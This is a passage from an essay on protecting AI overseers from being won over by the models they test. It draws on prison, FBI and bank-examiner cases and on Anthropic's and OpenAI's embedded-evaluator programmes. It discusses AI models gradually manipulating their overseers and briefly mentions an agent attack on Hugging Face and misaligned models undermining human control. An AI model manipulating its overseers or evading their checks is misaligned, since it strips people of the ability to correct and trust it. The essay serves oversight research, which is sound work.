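If 50 testers each met a supervisor for an hour every two weeks, the meetings would take about 2,600 hours a year, counting both people's time. That is roughly one and a half full-time jobs, a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing. Finding the supervisors may be harder. Almost everyone at an AI company uses its models, so the company would probably have to hire from outside, and an outsider may not know enough to tell a sensible technical judgement from an excuse. A psychologist paired with an engineer from another field might be able to. The meetings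 would also fail if testers came to see them as a loyalty test, because the testers would then say as little as possible.

### One record of warning signs

An AI company could lose track of warning signs, as the FBI did with its scattered reports about Leung. One manager might know that a tester had dropped a test, another that she had asked to give the model wider access, and a third that she had twice lowered the severity of a finding. Each decision might look reasonable until somebody saw them together.

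The company could keep a single record of such decisions for each model, with the reasons given at the time. Someone outside the testing team would read it at set intervals and could demand answers. There is strong evidence that scattered reports hurt the FBI, but much less that a single file would have prevented the harm, because Smith's superiors already had enough information to ask where Leung was getting her secrets.

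The record should cover how overseers do their work and leave out remarks that only show fondness for the model. A tester who calls a model "she" or says she will miss it has done nothing wrong, and many harmless colleagues will do the same. If the company wrote such remarks down, people would learn to hide them. Nuclear regulators focused on work when they told supervisors to look at, for example, whether an inspector accepts the plant's claims without checking. The record will still contain false alarms, so it should lead to a conversation before anyone considers discipline. The company must not let the person concerned, or a close friend, investigate the entries, as FBI headquarters did when it repeatedly left Smith to look into reports about his own asset.

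### Confidential reporting and training

Colleagues are often the first to notice that an overseer is being won over. At Clinton, someone raised concerns about Joyce Mitchell months before the escape, and nurses on Lawrence Ward wrote down their worries about a child's visits. In both places, the people who received the warnings did too little about them. A reporting channel therefore has to reach someone outside the team who can act.

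Some companies already have some of these safeguards. OpenAI (2026) describes an anonymous reporting line that has been open 24 hours a day since April 2024, and a ban on retaliation against employees who raise concerns. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible breaches of law or policy, and some issues may go to the board's audit committee. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI also expects managers to pass concerns on promptly.

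A channel like this suits a clear breach better than a gradual change in somebody's judgement. A tester who has noticed that her colleague keeps making allowances for a model may not see it as misconduct, or want to get him into trouble. The company could explicitly invite such reports and respond with a second review of the work. It should also let people report themselves early without ruining their careers. Kelly and Potter's review of prison studies lists amnesties among the recommended remedies, although nobody seems to have tested them properly. Such a channel costs little to set up, but it won't work if staff think reports get people sacked.

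Training testers would be cheap too, but it has the least convincing record. Denise Prell knew all about Mitchell's case when she began a relationship at the same prison, and Smith had investigated another agent's affair with a Soviet spy. A short course could still help AI testers describe what they notice. It could explain how training on human approval makes models agreeable and why a model's account of its own feelings is weak evidence. It might also teach testers to be suspicious if they start to think the usual rules don't fit a particular model. A company that relied on the course alone would be trusting testers to apply it when they are least inclined to.

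### What companies do now

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people or competitors. Instead, outsiders who can see the evidence are supposed to publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to be expert and independent, with no shares in the company and no dependence on it for money or operations.

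The six members of the METR team work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes further terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. It cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

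The comparison is a good one, and it applies to the risks as well. Some banking regulators move their lead supervisors every five years because they worry that supervisors will grow too close to the banks. Сизов mentions no time limit for METR's staff and no rule on how much they may talk with Claude, though a short news article could easily omit such details. The conditions on shares and money address ordinary conflicts of interest, but they would not stop an evaluator from growing fond of a model or of the people they work beside.

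OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for issues including disputes, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period usually requires people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluates, so it addresses the influence of future job prospects more than attachment to a model.

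Two of OpenAI's evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce, have stays of fixed length. The lengths were set for pilot projects rather than to limit closeness, but they would have a similar effect if the evaluators actually left at the end. Transluce already plans a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027, though the details are not final. Its published terms let OpenAI approve the staff it sends, and they restrict which models those staff can use, but not how long anyone may talk with a model.

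OpenAI has been stricter about contact with its employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's team may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantial conversation with others who approach it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that this kind of work has no standards yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the access fell short of what Sam Altman had promised in September.

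These restrictions may keep evaluators from becoming too friendly with OpenAI's staff, though that does not seem to be their purpose. They also make it harder to learn what is going on. Evaluators can still spend long hours with the models, and that contact matters most if an AI can win people over.

Some of the other terms would help against any kind of divided loyalty. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if the public version has gaps. At Ashworth, by comparison, staff saw only a short version of the report on the hostage-taking. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

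Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies remain an awkward subject. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, while METR relies on donations and refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator could follow the strictest rules on money and still be won over by a model, so companies need to address financial conflicts and the model's influence separately.

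Many companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes harmful manipulation, but it focuses on people misusing a model to change others' beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in its framework that year. It is hard to say whether any of the twelve fully covers gradual influence on a company's own overseers, since a company might deal with it under a broader heading such as misalignment. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake et al., 2025) treats a company's employees as possible targets and discusses how the company could argue that the risk is low.

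An overseer's loyalty matters more because there are no agreed tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. If a bank examiner goes easy on a bank, someone can compare her rating with the bank's accounts. But an AI evaluator often has to rely on judgement, and a colleague may not be able to tell a generous judgement from a correct one.

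### Objections to keeping overseers at a distance

The most obvious objection to keeping overseers at a distance is that they would know less. Apollo Research argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because such problems arise much earlier in development. Some of the danger also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to trouble, which an outsider cannot learn by chatting with the model. Von Arx told NPR that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

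The need to find faults is a strong argument against keeping every overseer away from the model, but a weaker one against keeping only some of them away. Overseers close to the model would find most of the faults, and more distant ones would check their conclusions and make the decisions. A company with only distant overseers would lose more from missed faults than it gained in impartiality.

Staff may also resent being watched. Safety researchers have often thought hard about the risks, and some would take a file of their "warning signs" as an insult. If they stop speaking openly, the company loses its best source of information. A dispute at OpenAI illustrates this risk. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that its handling of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They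 worried that conduct that was normal one month could lead to dismissal the next. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

That dispute was about sharing information, not screening or surveillance, and the three had an obvious interest in how people saw it. But their point about unclear rules applies here too. A company that wants to review its overseers' decisions should tell them in advance what it records, who reads it and what consequences can follow, and apply the same rules to senior staff. Reviewing decisions is also less intrusive than guessing how overseers feel.

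Finally, these safeguards may not be worth the expense for current models. There is no well-documented case of an AI company's tester hiding a dangerous result for a model's sake. Lemoine told his managers what he thought and had little power to do anything else. Complacency is a much better documented problem, and a company with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on giving overseers more time and fewer approvals to click through.

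This is a good argument against the expensive measures, such as strict limits on contact or frequent rotation. A company could wait to introduce them until it has measured whether its testers become more lenient towards a model they know well. The argument is less convincing against separation of duties, a second review of important decisions and a way to report concerns outside the team. These measures cost less and also catch careless, frightened or bribed overseers, so they would be worth having even if no model ever won anyone over.
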